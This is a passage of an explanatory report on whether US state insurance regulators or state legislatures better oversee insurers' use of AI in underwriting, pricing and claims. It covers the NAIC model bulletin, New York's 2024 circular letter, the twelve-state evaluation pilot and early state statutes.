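# Insurance regulators or state legislatures: which oversees AI decision systems better?

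## How insurers use algorithms, and who can make rules for them

Insurance companies in the United States use statistical and AI models to help decide whom to cover, what to charge and which claims to pay. Most of the rules for those decisions come from the states. In each state, the legislature and the insurance department can write or apply these rules. The legislature passes insurance law, and the department, an agency led by a commissioner, licenses insurers and inspects their conduct. Both have moved to oversee insurers' AI since 2020, but they disagree about which should lead.

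### Underwriting, pricing and claims

Underwriting is the decision whether to insure someone and on what terms. An insurer gathers facts about the applicant, estimates the chance and size of a loss, and either assigns the applicant to a risk class or declines the application. Pricing turns the risk class into a premium. Claims handling begins after a loss, when the insurer checks that the policy covers it, estimates the cost, looks for signs of fraud, and pays, reduces or refuses the claim.

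Insurers use models in underwriting, pricing and claims. Since 2021 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators work together, has surveyed insurers one line of business at a time. According to the summary in the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), life insurers reported using models to issue policies faster, assign risk classes, and approve or deny applications. Auto and home insurers reported using them to score risks and set relativities, the multipliers that raise or lower a base premium for a given characteristic (a relativity of 1.25 turns a $1,000 premium into $1,250). In claims, the same companies use AI to read accident photographs, estimate settlements and flag fraud. Health insurers use it in deciding claims and in prior authorization, where the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay.

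Insurers' models differ in how much of the decision they leave to a person. The NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* includes companies' 2023 classifications of their models by influence. Of the models for approving and denying applications, 29 ran with no human intervention, 11 suggested an answer to a person who then decided, 4 only supplied information, and 10 fitted none of those descriptions. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026), which compares the NAIC's four surveys, found that in claims and fraud detection insurers more often use AI to advise or inform their staff.

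Estimates of how many insurers use AI depend on the source and on the definition of AI. The NAIC found that 88 percent of auto insurers, 70 percent of home insurers and 58 percent of life insurers used AI, planned to use it or were exploring it. For health insurers, Cole and colleagues give 84 percent and the NAIC 92 percent, from the same 93 companies. These shares overstate actual use. Only 76 of the 161 life insurers, or 47 percent, were using AI at the time, and the life and health surveys counted generalized linear models, a statistical method from the 1970s, as machine learning.

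Newer surveys count only companies already using AI, not those planning or exploring it. Moody's, the credit rating agency, found that two-thirds of North American insurers and brokers had AI in production across core operations, as Recamara reported in *AI now mainstream at North American insurers* (2026). AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, put the figure at 41 percent of more than 150 insurers and managing agents. In a survey by the broker WTW of 59 property and casualty insurers, which cover homes, cars and liability, close to 80 percent relied on advanced pricing models and 33 percent used analytics to detect claims fraud (Insurance Journal, 2026). Sixteen percent used AI to assist human underwriters, though 60 percent planned to make that a priority by 2028. A rule on pricing would therefore apply to models already in use, but outside life insurance, a rule on underwriting could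 still take effect before most of the models it would govern.

### Why the states regulate insurance

In *Paul v. Virginia* (1868), the Supreme Court held that insurance was not interstate commerce, which put it beyond federal regulation. The Court in effect reversed itself in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Insurance Regulation*, many people worried that the new ruling had undone the states' power to tax and regulate insurers. Congress responded in 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act.

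The McCarran-Ferguson Act, now the *Regulation of Insurance* (2023) chapter of the United States Code, subjects the business of insurance to state law. Federal law ordinarily overrides conflicting state law, but under the Act, a state law made to regulate insurance survives unless the federal law "specifically relates to the business of insurance". The Act also exempts insurance business that states regulate from federal antitrust law, except in cases of boycott or coercion, so state regulation protects insurers as well as constraining them. Congress removed most of that exemption for health insurers in 2021.

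Health insurance is the large exception to state control. The federal government has a role in regulating it through Medicare, Medicaid and the Affordable Care Act. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 also prevents states from applying their insurance laws to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, so a state rule on AI in claims doesn't protect those workers.

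Every state has a department that licenses insurers and agents, checks that companies can pay what they owe, regulates the content of policies and watches how insurers treat customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025). *States maintain iron grip on insurance regulation*, an article on the trade news site InsuranceNewsNet, reports that commissioners also approve insurers' product filings. Some states elect the commissioner and others appoint one. Florida's process is unusually elaborate. The governor, attorney general, chief financial officer and commissioner of agriculture choose the insurance regulator by majority vote, and the majority must include both the governor and the chief financial officer, according to the NAIC's *Organization of State Insurance Departments* (2025).

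Two national bodies draft model texts that states can adopt. The chief insurance regulators of the fifty states, the District of Columbia and five territories govern the NAIC, which dates from 1871. Its model laws have no force until a legislature enacts them, a process that the Congressional Research Service calls "lengthy and uncertain". The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) dates from 1969. Its participants are state legislators, mostly from committees on insurance and financial institutions, who write their own model laws. NCOIL's *History & Purpose* lists among the organization's aims defending state jurisdiction under McCarran-Ferguson and asserting legislators' right to make insurance policy.

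Regulators draft model laws through the NAIC, but only legislators can pass them, and legislators also draft their own through NCOIL. In InsuranceNewsNet's *NCOIL members fight for lead role in insurance regulation*, NCOIL chief executive Thomas Considine said that in a system built from scratch, NCOIL would write the model laws and the NAIC would write the model regulations. He conceded that the system does not work that way and is unlikely to change after so many decades.

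### Statute, regulation, bulletin, examination

Legislatures and departments act on insurers through four instruments.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Anyone the text covers, including firms outside insurance | The penalties in the text, which may include fines, loss of license or a suit by the attorney general; a consumer can sue only if the law allows it |
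| Regulation | The insurance department, under power that a statute gives it | The insurers, and sometimes others, that the department oversees | Penalties under the statute behind it |
| Bulletin | The insurance department, on its own | Nobody, beyond what existing law already requires | Nothing for ignoring the bulletin itself; the department can act if the insurer also broke a statute or regulation |
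| Examination | The insurance department, usually of one insurer | The insurer under examination, which must answer and open its records | Orders or fines under whichever law the examiners find the insurer broke |

A statute can create a duty that did not exist before. A regulation fills in the detail of one, and a court can strike it down if the department has gone further than the statute permits. Bulletins are easy to misread, because they often look like rules. The NAIC (2023) drafted its model bulletin on AI for departments to "remind" insurers that existing law, such as the state's unfair trade practices act, covers decisions they make with AI, and to tell them what the department expects. That text carries no authority of its own and takes effect only state by state, as InsuranceNewsNet noted in *AI is here, but who will regulate it?*

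An insurance department uses examinations to check whether insurers are following existing rules, not to make new ones. The relevant kind here is the market conduct examination, which looks at how an insurer treats its customers. Market conduct inquiries range from analysis of the market to a targeted examination of one company, and a consumer's complaint can lead to an examination. Under the model bulletin, examiners can ask an insurer for its written AI program, its methods for managing data and checking for bias, and information on any particular model and its results.

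Insurance departments may still have trouble examining a model that an insurer bought. Cole and colleagues report that about 16 percent of home insurers and 12 percent of health insurers had contracts for outside data or models that limited what they could disclose to regulators, compared with 2 to 4 percent of life insurers. Departments also don't always use their examination power for enforcement. Fourteen states ran the life insurance survey under their market conduct authority, but they agreed beforehand not to use the answers to judge any company's compliance, and they keep each company's answers confidential.

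### Unfair discrimination, old and new

Insurers routinely discriminate among customers by risk, for example by charging a smoker more than a non-smoker for life cover. The law forbids only unfair discrimination, a term whose meaning has shifted. In its older sense, it means treating people with similar risk differently. Pennsylvania's statute bars insurers from distinguishing among people of the "same class and essentially the same hazard" by reason of race, religion, occupation, place of residence and several other traits. A price difference that reflects a real difference in expected losses is fair in this sense.

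Newer rules also address outcomes for protected groups, such as people of a particular race. A Colorado regulation requires insurers to check whether outside data and the models that use them produce unfair discrimination by race, and to fix it if so. New York's insurance regulator wrote in a 2024 circular letter that insurers should not use such data or models in underwriting or pricing unless they can establish that the data and models are not based in any way on a protected class. Texas went in the other direction with a 2025 AI statute that forbids intentional discrimination but specifies that unequal results are not enough to prove intent. Insurers subject to the state's insurance discrimination laws are exempt from that provision.

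Much of the concern is about proxy discrimination, which means disadvantaging a protected group through a variable that stands in for membership in it. Such a variable can still look like a good predictor. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 500 belong to group A, where 2 in every thousand people die each year, and 500 belong to group B, where 4 in every thousand do. A purchased score flags 50 people in A and 250 in B, but within each group the flagged people die at the same rate as the rest. An insurer that compares only flagged with unflagged applicants will see death rates of about 3.7 and 2.7 per thousand and conclude that the score predicts death, when the difference arises only because the score roughly separates B from A.

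The check is to compare flagged and unflagged people within each group. In this example, the difference then disappears. An insurer that does not record group membership has to estimate it first. A score like this one also fails the older standard, since two members of group A with identical risk would pay different premiums. The difficult case is a variable that predicts deaths within each group but also flags group B more often. The older standard permits it, but under a standard based on outcomes, the insurer may have to justify the variable or drop it.

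*Huskey v. State Farm*, a pending class action that Cole and colleagues describe, has elements of both meanings. Black policyholders allege that the insurer's algorithmic tools led it to process their claims differently. One plaintiff compares the handling of their claim with that of a White neighbor's claim for similar roof damage. The plaintiffs do not allege racial animus.

### One refused applicant

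In a hypothetical case, Denise Walker, a 46-year-old school bus driver, applies online for a 20-year, $250,000 life insurance policy. The insurer buys her prescription history, credit-based insurance score, driving record and court records, but one of the court records, an eviction, belongs to a different Denise Walker. A model scores the data, and within minutes the insurer sends a refusal that cites only its underwriting criteria.

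In the NAIC's life insurance survey, 29 of the 49 companies that answered the question had automated approval or denial in production, and another 6 were planning or exploring it. Twenty companies used credit-based insurance scores in pricing or underwriting, 21 used driving behavior and 15 used public records. No more than 16 of 43 companies told customers about the public records data, and no more than 16 had a process for disputing it.

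Walker may have two grievances that she cannot see. The eviction record is wrong, and the score may also disadvantage a group she belongs to. If the eviction came from a consumer report, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 would require the insurer to tell her that it had relied on one and would let her dispute the error. For purchased data outside that Act, she depends on her state for protection.

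A statute could do the most for her. The legislature could give her a right to be told the reason for a decision, to have a person review it, or to sue. But Cole and colleagues found no enacted AI law that expressly lets a consumer sue an insurer over its use of AI. Bills in Pennsylvania and Rhode Island would allow such suits, but both concern health insurers, so they would not help Walker. Older law may not let her sue either. In 1996 a federal court held that a claimant could not sue under Pennsylvania's Unfair Insurance Practices Act.

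The department could issue a regulation requiring every life insurer to test its purchased data for unfair effects. If the score marks down Walker's group, the test might reveal this, and the insurer would then have to change the model. The test would probably miss the eviction error, because a mistake about one person leaves no statistical pattern.

A bulletin offers Walker less protection. The department can use one to state that it expects insurers to notify consumers when AI is in use, as the NAIC's model text does. But if Walker's insurer sends no notice, she has no claim on that ground, and the department would need to show that the insurer broke an existing law before acting against it.

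Walker can prompt an examination by complaining to the insurance department. Examiners could demand the model's inputs, find the eviction wrongly attributed to her, and look for other applicants whom the insurer had confused with someone else. The department might also press the company to reconsider her application. But she would have to suspect the data before complaining about it, and she has only a form letter.

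### Six tests of effectiveness

Walker's case suggests six tests for comparing what legislatures and regulators have done.

1. Binding force: whether an insurer that ignores the instrument faces a penalty that somebody has the power to impose.
2. Reach: which companies, lines of insurance and outside vendors the instrument covers, and in how many states. A health insurance law does nothing for a life insurance applicant.
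3. Detection of harm: whether anyone outside the insurer is likely to learn that a model is making mistakes or disadvantaging a group. Complaints alone will miss people who do not know that a model was involved.
4. Correction: whether the insurer then has to repair the model, and whether the people it has already refused get a fresh decision or compensation. An insurer can do one without the other.
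5. Speed of revision: how long it takes to change the rule when insurers change their technology.
6. Durability: whether the instrument would survive a new commissioner, a new legislative majority, a lawsuit or an act of Congress. Durability often comes at the expense of speed, since a text that one commissioner can rewrite alone is also a text that the next commissioner can withdraw alone.

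## The case for insurance regulators, and what their guidance has done

The argument for letting insurance departments lead is that they can start from powers they already hold. They can inspect insurers' files and enforce laws against unfair treatment, their staff know the business, and a commissioner can revise guidance without a vote by the legislature. Regulators have put this approach into practice through the NAIC's 2023 model bulletin and a set of examination questions they tested in 2026. They have moved quickly, but their publications are much better documented than any changes insurers have made.

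### What a department can already do

An insurance department can demand an insurer's records by citing its examination authority, before anyone has proved harm, while a refused applicant usually has to sue to see them and needs a legal claim to do so. In the model bulletin, the NAIC warned insurers to expect questions about any of their AI systems during an investigation, whether or not they have a written AI program. Departments can also hire outside specialists. This access matters most for people like Denise Walker, the refused life insurance applicant, because they cannot complain about a model they don't know exists.

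Existing law supplies the duties. The NAIC rests the bulletin on five model laws, and each department fills in the citation to its own state's version:

- The Unfair Trade Practices Act defines and prohibits unfair and deceptive conduct by insurers.
- The Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act sets standards for investigating and settling claims.
- The Corporate Governance Annual Disclosure Act makes insurers report on how they govern themselves, which the NAIC reads as covering their governance of AI.
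- The Property and Casualty Model Rating Law requires that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory.
- The Market Conduct Surveillance Model Law sets out how departments investigate insurers' treatment of customers.

The rating law covers property and casualty insurance only, so an applicant for life insurance depends mainly on the law of unfair trade practices.

The regulators' central legal claim is that these laws apply whatever method an insurer uses. If an underwriter may not refuse applicants arbitrarily, an insurer may not use a model to do so either. On this view, a special AI statute adds little and could open a gap, because insurers would have a reason to argue that their models fell outside its definition of AI. Regulators already faced a version of that argument in July 2026, when the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), the industry's trade association,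 objected that the definition of "AI system" in the regulators' examination questions might cover fixed pricing formulas.

Insurance departments supervise insurers' finances as well as their treatment of customers. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best explained to the NAIC's working group on AI why this is useful, according to August 2026 minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). A claims tool may begin as an operational problem, but it becomes a regulatory problem if it treats customers inconsistently, and a financial one if its errors distort payments or reserves. A court hearing one customer's case would see only part of this. In a December 2025 discussion recorded by the NAIC (2026), a participant named Gendron similarly called financial risk "inextricably linked" to potential consumer harm. The regulators chose to write one set of AI questions for both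 financial examiners and those who review the treatment of customers, partly because they lacked the resources for two.

Finally, a department can change its guidance quickly. In the autumn of 2026 the working group planned three drafts of its examination questions: version 5.0 in September with 30 days for comment, version 6.0 in October with 14 days, and version 7.0 for a vote in November. A legislature that meets for only part of the year would struggle to amend a statute at that pace.

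Insurance departments can also issue binding rules. In 2026, California adopted solvency requirements under which insurers must assess how AI, climate risks and cyber threats could affect their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026). These requirements protect an insurer's ability to pay claims but do not address whether a model wrongly refused an applicant.

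### The precedent of price optimization

Insurance departments had already used bulletins against another pricing technique, price optimization. In the sense regulators objected to, this means setting a premium partly by how large an increase the customer will tolerate before switching insurers. For example, two drivers might each have expected losses of $900 a year. If a model predicts that one will leave when the bill passes $1,000 and the other when it passes $1,150, the insurer can charge the second driver $150 more for the same risk.

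Maryland's insurance department issued a bulletin against price optimization in October 2014, and more than a dozen other jurisdictions, including Ohio, California and Florida, had followed by the end of 2015. They did not need new statutes because state rating laws already prohibited unfair discrimination in its older sense, which is charging different prices for the same risk. In 2015 the NAIC also published a white paper recommending that states bar insurers from basing an individual's rate on sensitivity to price, willingness to shop around or likelihood of complaining.

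The episode shows that departments can agree on a reading of the law within about a year, but it is a weaker precedent for AI. Auto and home insurers generally have to file their rates, so departments could look for price optimization in those filings and object to it. Insurers do not ordinarily file individual refusals or claims decisions. Price optimization also violated the older standard, whereas a model that marks down one racial group more often may comply with it. The number of bulletins does not show how far renewal prices changed afterward.

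### What the model bulletin asks of insurers

In its model bulletin, the NAIC interprets existing law to require, at a minimum, that insurers' decisions not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory". The word "inaccurate" would help Walker, whose insurer refused her because of another woman's eviction. An insurance department could treat the refusal as a violation without showing that the model disadvantaged any group. The insurer could still dispute that interpretation in court.

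The NAIC expects every insurer to meet the standard by having a written program for its use of AI. Senior managers who answer to the board should be responsible for the program. It should cover each stage of the insurance business, from product design to claims and fraud detection, and each stage of a system's life, from design to retirement. It should also cover systems bought from vendors.

The insurer first assesses the risk itself, and that assessment determines how strict the program needs to be. It should consider what kind of decision the system affects, how badly a mistake could hurt someone, how much people are involved in the final decision, whether the company can explain the result to the consumer, and how much it relies on outside data and models. A model that denies life insurance without human review would need much more control than one that sorts incoming mail.

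The NAIC suggests that insurers govern AI through committees of actuaries, data scientists, underwriters, claims staff and lawyers, clear chains of command, and independent reviewers at successive stages. It says companies should keep enough documentation to show that they followed their own procedures. It does not require a particular structure, and an insurer can use its existing risk management program or borrow a framework from a standards body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

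Under the testing provisions, insurers should keep an inventory of their predictive models and records of how they built them, and check for errors, unfair discrimination and model drift. Drift is the decline in a model's performance as conditions change from those in its training data. For example, a model that learned repair costs from 2021 invoices may underestimate them in 2026 even if nobody has changed it. One method the NAIC mentions is to compare a model's results on unseen data before launch with its results in use.

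In its bulletin, the NAIC says that a department "expects" insurers to have a written program but only "encourages" them to test for bias. The bulletin sets no measure of bias and no level at which a disparity becomes unacceptable. It defines an "adverse consumer outcome" to include only decisions that already violate the standards a department enforces. An insurer could therefore follow the bulletin and keep using a variable that disadvantages a protected group, if existing law allows it.

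An insurer should investigate a vendor and its data before buying. Contracts should give the insurer audit rights and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators "where appropriate and available". This is a large qualification because some insurers have already signed contracts that limit what they can tell an insurance department.

During an examination, a department can ask whether the program covers all of the insurer's AI systems and request evidence that staff follow it. For a particular model, examiners can request the source and history of the data, the thresholds the company uses and the validation results. They can also ask for vendor contracts and any audits of the vendor. With those documents, an examiner could trace Walker's eviction record back to the firm that supplied it.

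The bulletin closes by allowing insurers to show compliance in ways other than those it describes. The NAIC says it aims to make its expectations known, not to prescribe specific practices or documents. Still, an insurer without a written program would have a harder time persuading examiners that a suspicious result was an isolated error.

### New York's more demanding letter

New York's Department of Financial Services issued its own guidance, Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, on July 11, 2024. Like the NAIC's bulletin, it interprets existing law. It covers underwriting and pricing, not claims, so it is narrower than the bulletin, but it is much more specific about how insurers should look for discrimination.

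Under the letter, an insurer should first assess whether its external data or AI system has a disproportionate adverse effect on similarly situated customers or on members of a protected class. If it does, the insurer should determine whether there is a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If there isn't, it should change its practice. If there is, it should still search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would meet its business needs.

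One measure the department suggests is the adverse impact ratio, which is the rate at which a protected group receives a favorable outcome divided by the rate for a comparison group. If an insurer approved 60 percent of applicants in the protected group and 80 percent in the comparison group, the ratio would be 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75. A ratio below 1 means the protected group did worse, and the later steps are meant to explain why. If a less discriminatory model raised the protected group's approvals to 72 percent and predicted deaths just as well, the ratio would rise to 0.90 and the insurer would have little reason to keep the old model.

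New York also expects insurers to give more information to people they turn down. The insurer should tell an applicant what information it relied on and the specific source. If Walker lived in New York and her insurer followed the letter, she would learn about the eviction record and could point out the mistake. Under the NAIC's text, the insurer should tell consumers that it uses AI and provide "appropriate levels of information", which might be a sentence on the application form.

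New York's letter shows that guidance based on existing law can be quite precise, so the NAIC chose to keep its model bulletin general. It probably did so partly because it needed a text that commissioners in very different states could accept.

### Which states have adopted the bulletin

Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia had adopted the model bulletin by May 1, 2026, according to the NAIC (2026). Alaska was first, on February 1, 2024, less than two months after the NAIC finished the text. By the end of that year, 21 jurisdictions had adopted it. Only four more followed in 2025, the last being Hawaii in December, and none did so in the first four months of 2026.

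| Position on May 1, 2026 | Number | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model bulletin in 2024 | 21 | Alaska, Arkansas, Connecticut, District of Columbia, Illinois, Iowa, Kentucky, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Nevada, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia, Washington, West Virginia |
| Adopted it in 2025 | 4 | Delaware, Hawaii, New Jersey, Wisconsin |
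| Had separate insurance guidance or regulation | 4 | California, Colorado, New York, Texas |
| On neither list | 22 | All other states, including Florida, Georgia and Ohio |

The four states with separate texts, Colorado, California, Texas and New York, differ widely in what they require of insurers, so grouping them together as states that regulate insurers' AI would be misleading. Colorado has a binding regulation, which took effect in November 2023. California issued its bulletin in 2022 and Texas in 2020, both before the NAIC's model, so neither was a response to it.

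The count of 25 has similar problems. The NAIC cautions that its map does not reflect any judgment about whether a state's text contains all the elements of the model. The count also treats every state equally, so Vermont adds as much as Illinois. But a large insurer that sells in 40 states would probably write one AI program and use it everywhere, so the bulletin may influence what it does in states that never adopted it. A small insurer that operates only in Georgia would have no such reason to write one.

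By April 2026, regulators were turning from adoption to implementation, according to Hilton (2026) in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*. For implementation, they needed a way to find out what insurers had done.

### The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement

The NAIC's answer is the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of four questionnaires, called exhibits, for examiners to send to insurers. The working group renamed it from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to reduce confusion about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. It is not a certification program, a rating system or a new law. Examiners can use it in market conduct examinations, reviews of an insurer's finances or separate inquiries. They can drop or change questions, and no state has to use it. The details below are from version 5.0, which the NAIC prepared at the end of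 August 2026.

In **Exhibit A**, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses and how many it introduced recently in each of 13 areas, including underwriting, claims, marketing and reinsurance. It also reports how many of its models directly affect consumers and how many materially affect its finances. It divides both of these counts into generalized linear models, generative or agentic AI (which creates content or carries out a series of steps by itself), and other machine learning. Examiners may stop after this exhibit if the company uses little AI or only low-risk systems.

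The definitions in Exhibit A affect how much examiners see. "Materiality" is a dollar amount large enough to change an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position. Refusing Walker a $250,000 policy would fall far below that amount, so her case would show up only in the consumer columns. Those columns cover systems that make a decision or suggest one to a person, but not systems that only supply information, even if the underwriter nearly always follows it. An insurer could therefore report fewer models with direct consumer impact by describing a risk score as information rather than a recommendation.

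The second part of Exhibit A reduces that problem by letting regulators request the company's model inventory, with a description of what each model does, its effect on consumers and its level of risk before any controls. An examiner might then notice that a supposedly informational score is used directly in refusals.

**Exhibit B** covers the insurer's written AI program. The department chooses between open questions and a checklist. In the open version, insurers explain who maintains the program, how often the board hears about it, how they test their own and their vendors' systems, and how they make models' decisions explainable. For systems that affect consumers, they also describe how they find and correct errors, whether a person is involved, and whether they cut staff when they introduced the system. In the checklist, the insurer cites the document and page that cover each of 16 subjects,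 such as consumer complaints about AI, privacy, and compliance with state and federal law. These references let an examiner check that a policy exists but are less useful for learning whether anyone follows it.

In **Exhibit C**, the insurer answers 15 questions about each high-risk model, covering who built it, what its limitations are, whether the insurer can modify it, when the insurer last tested it, and how it checks for drift and unfair discrimination. Where the law permits, the insurer must also disclose any action taken against it over the model, from informal agreements to fines.

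Insurers set the criteria for "high-risk". If Walker's insurer had classed its refusal model as moderate, an examiner who asked only about high-risk models would not see it in Exhibit C. Examiners can avoid this by first requesting the inventory, then naming the models they want. Insurers also describe their tests in their own words, and the exhibit doesn't require approval rates by race or any other standard result, so two companies' answers might be hard to compare.

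**Exhibit D** lists 24 types of data, including insurance scores, criminal convictions, driving behavior, medical information, social media and household composition, plus a row for others the regulator specifies. For each type a model uses, the insurer explains how the model uses it and whether the data came from inside the company or from a named vendor. Proxy discrimination often begins with purchased data, so this exhibit is the most likely to help an examiner find a suspect variable.

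But the list has gaps. Eviction records have no separate row, so examiners might miss the data behind Walker's refusal unless they asked for court records. Even from a complete answer, they would learn only which types of data the model uses, not how often the records belong to the wrong person. To find that out, they would have to pull a sample of refusals and check the records against the applicants.

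One dispute over scope concerned generalized linear models, the older statistical method that many insurers use for pricing. The ACLI argued that including them would add paperwork with little benefit because they are transparent and examiners already understand them. In version 5.0, the regulators kept the models in but let examiners count them separately and narrow their inquiries. The regulators' reason for keeping them is sound, since a transparent formula shows how much weight a credit-based score receives, but examiners still have to test whether the score is standing in for race.

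### The twelve-state pilot

Before adopting the supplement, the NAIC arranged for states to try it on real companies. *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), a plan from early in the year, named Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. California and Louisiana joined later. The NAIC reported that the pilot began in March and was to run through September. New York and Texas, two of the states with their own AI guidance, did not take part. Florida and Louisiana took part without having adopted the model bulletin, which suggests that a department can be interested in examining AI without publishing expectations about it.

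States concentrated on insurers based in their own state and on systems that could cause serious harm to consumers or to the company. Some added the questions to examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as separate questionnaires. When the working group met on June 1, some states had not sent any inquiries because they were waiting to fit the exhibits into their examination schedules (NAIC, 2026). That left them at most four months to finish by September 30, and the NAIC said in its timeline that some states might not.

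Regulators who took part spoke well of the process. The 12 states met almost weekly, and Florida's representative, Nicole Crockett, credited their close collaboration for the pilot's effectiveness. The states also surveyed the participating companies about their experience. Trade associations, however, had heavily criticized the project before it began, Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. The ACLI took a more cooperative tone in its later letter but proposed deleting all of Exhibit D as too broad and burdensome.

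The NAIC ran the pilot to learn whether the exhibits helped insurers explain their AI governance and helped regulators understand it, and what training examiners might need. It did not set out to measure whether insurers' models treated people fairly or whether the questions led any company to change its models. Each state could also alter the questions, which would make the answers difficult to combine.

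The questions in the NAIC's AI systems evaluation tool may affect companies before any state formally adopts them. Mondaq's article for insurers, *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI systems evaluation tool*, warned that a pilot request could serve as an early examination and influence which companies regulators look at more closely. A compliance officer who takes that warning seriously has a reason to document the company's AI program before answering. This is a practical advantage of having the questions come from the agency that will conduct the next examination.

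The pilot's scope was still changing near its end. In September 2026, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* described the pilot's expansion amid growing concern about AI from within the AI industry. The NAIC planned to consider adopting version 7.0 at its national meeting in Dallas on November 14–17, 2026. Adoption would give departments a common text but would not require them to use it, and insurers' answers would remain confidential under each state's law.

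### Signs of change inside insurers

Imsirovic spoke to the working group in August 2026, more than two and a half years after the model bulletin became available. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, asked whether insurers were putting their AI procedures in writing. Imsirovic answered that most of what he heard came in conversation and that he had not seen much documentation. When he asked insurers about governance, they most consistently answered that a human was "in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in the decision.

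This evidence is weak but worrying. AM Best has no official process for collecting information on AI governance, so Imsirovic was describing what companies chose to tell a rating firm, and an insurer might have a detailed program he never saw. But a written program is the main thing regulators ask for in the bulletin, and a department chief in a state that had adopted it still needed to ask an outsider whether insurers were creating such programs.

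Imsirovic also told the regulators that a written program would not be enough, because two companies can have the same policy and govern their AI very differently. He suggested looking for cases where a reviewer had overruled or stopped a system, and for changes a company made when its monitoring found a problem. He said a dashboard that never leads to any change is weak evidence of control. Version 5.0 of the supplement moves partway toward this standard. Insurers must describe how they find and resolve errors and whether a human is involved, but they are not asked for an example of a person reversing the model.

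An examiner could ask for one anyway. In Walker's case, the examiner could usefully ask for the last 50 refusals that a human reviewer overturned. If the company could not produce any from thousands of automated refusals, the examiner would have good reason to doubt that anyone was reviewing them.

Enforcement is also hard to count because a bulletin creates no offense. A department that penalized Walker's insurer would cite the state's unfair trade practices act and might never mention the bulletin or AI in its order. The public would also not see some outcomes, since the actions insurers must list in Exhibit C include informal agreements and voluntary compliance plans, which a department can reach without a public hearing. Counting public orders that mention the bulletin would therefore understate what departments do. Counting the states that have adopted it doesn't measure enforcement,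 since a state can adopt the bulletin without acting on it.

Confidentiality makes this harder to resolve. Insurers are more willing to hand over model inventories and vendor contracts if competitors and plaintiffs cannot see them, so departments learn more. But outsiders then have to take the department's word that it is using the information well. The NAIC could publish totals without naming companies, as it did with its surveys of insurers' AI use. The first item on the checklist in Exhibit B is whether and when the company adopted a written AI program. Totals for that item alone, published by state, would let outsiders compare insurers based in states that adopted the bulletin with those based elsewhere.

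The comparison would need care because states that adopted the bulletin may already have had more active departments and more advanced insurers. A better test would follow the same companies over time and check whether written programs or corrected models increased after their home state adopted the text. An increase would not prove that customers were better off, but it would be the first solid evidence that the bulletin had changed what insurers do.

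The work also depends on particular officials. Wisconsin's commissioner, Nathan Houdek, chaired the working group through the pilot and left office on December 4, 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Wisconsin Insurance Commissioner Houdek Stepping Down* (2026). His deputy, Rebecca Easland, is filling in, and the incoming governor, David Crowley, will be able to appoint a permanent successor. Wisconsin adopted the model bulletin in March 2025, and the next commissioner could strengthen it, leave it unused or withdraw it without the legislature's agreement. Other states would still have the NAIC's text, but Wisconsin insurers could not be sure that their department would keep asking the same questions.

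Some regulators' plans suggest that they want more than written expectations. Connecticut was among the first states to adopt the model bulletin, in February 2024, and it took part in the pilot. In December 2026 it proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). The proposal would also require insurers to have a way to halt unauthorized actions by an AI system. The bulletin encourages testing but lets insurers decide how much is enough, so a duty to keep testing would be a substantial change.

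## The case for legislatures, and what their statutes have done

An insurance department can enforce only laws the legislature has passed. A commissioner who thinks refused applicants deserve an explanation can recommend one in a bulletin, but only legislators can make it a right. Since 2024, state legislatures have passed about a dozen laws on AI in health insurance decisions but have done little about underwriting. Colorado's legislature passed a much broader AI act in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect.

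### What only a legislature can do

Supporters of legislative leadership argue first that consumers need new rights. In September 2025, Peter Kochenburger of the Southern University Law Center told the NAIC's working group on AI that insurance customers have virtually no transparency except under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to the minutes. A legislature could require insurers to name the record behind every refusal, whatever its source, and let applicants sue an insurer that kept it hidden. Denise Walker would then learn about the other woman's eviction. New York's insurance department asks for a similar explanation in its 2024 letter, but it cannot give anyone a right to sue.

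A legislature can also regulate companies that hold no insurance license. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* describes technology companies competing to sell claims-review AI to insurers and to the administrators that process claims for others. A 2026 Colorado statute on AI in coverage decisions, House Bill 1139, applies to pharmacy benefit managers (which run drug coverage) and private review firms as well as insurers, according to *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026). Indiana's 2026 act limits insurers' use of AI to reduce payments. It also forbids doctors and hospitals to submit AI-generated claims that no person has reviewed, a rule that an insurance commissioner has no power to impose on a hospital.

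Statutes can also carry penalties. J.P. Wieske, who represents the American InsurTech Council, a group of insurance technology firms, wants states to write the NAIC's model bulletin into statute. He told legislators in November 2025 that some states rarely issue bulletins and that a statute would give departments "some ability to enforce" the governance procedures, according to the minutes in NCOIL's *Financial Services & Multi-Lines Issues Committee* (2026). His concession that the bulletin alone is hard to enforce is notable because he represents an industry group.

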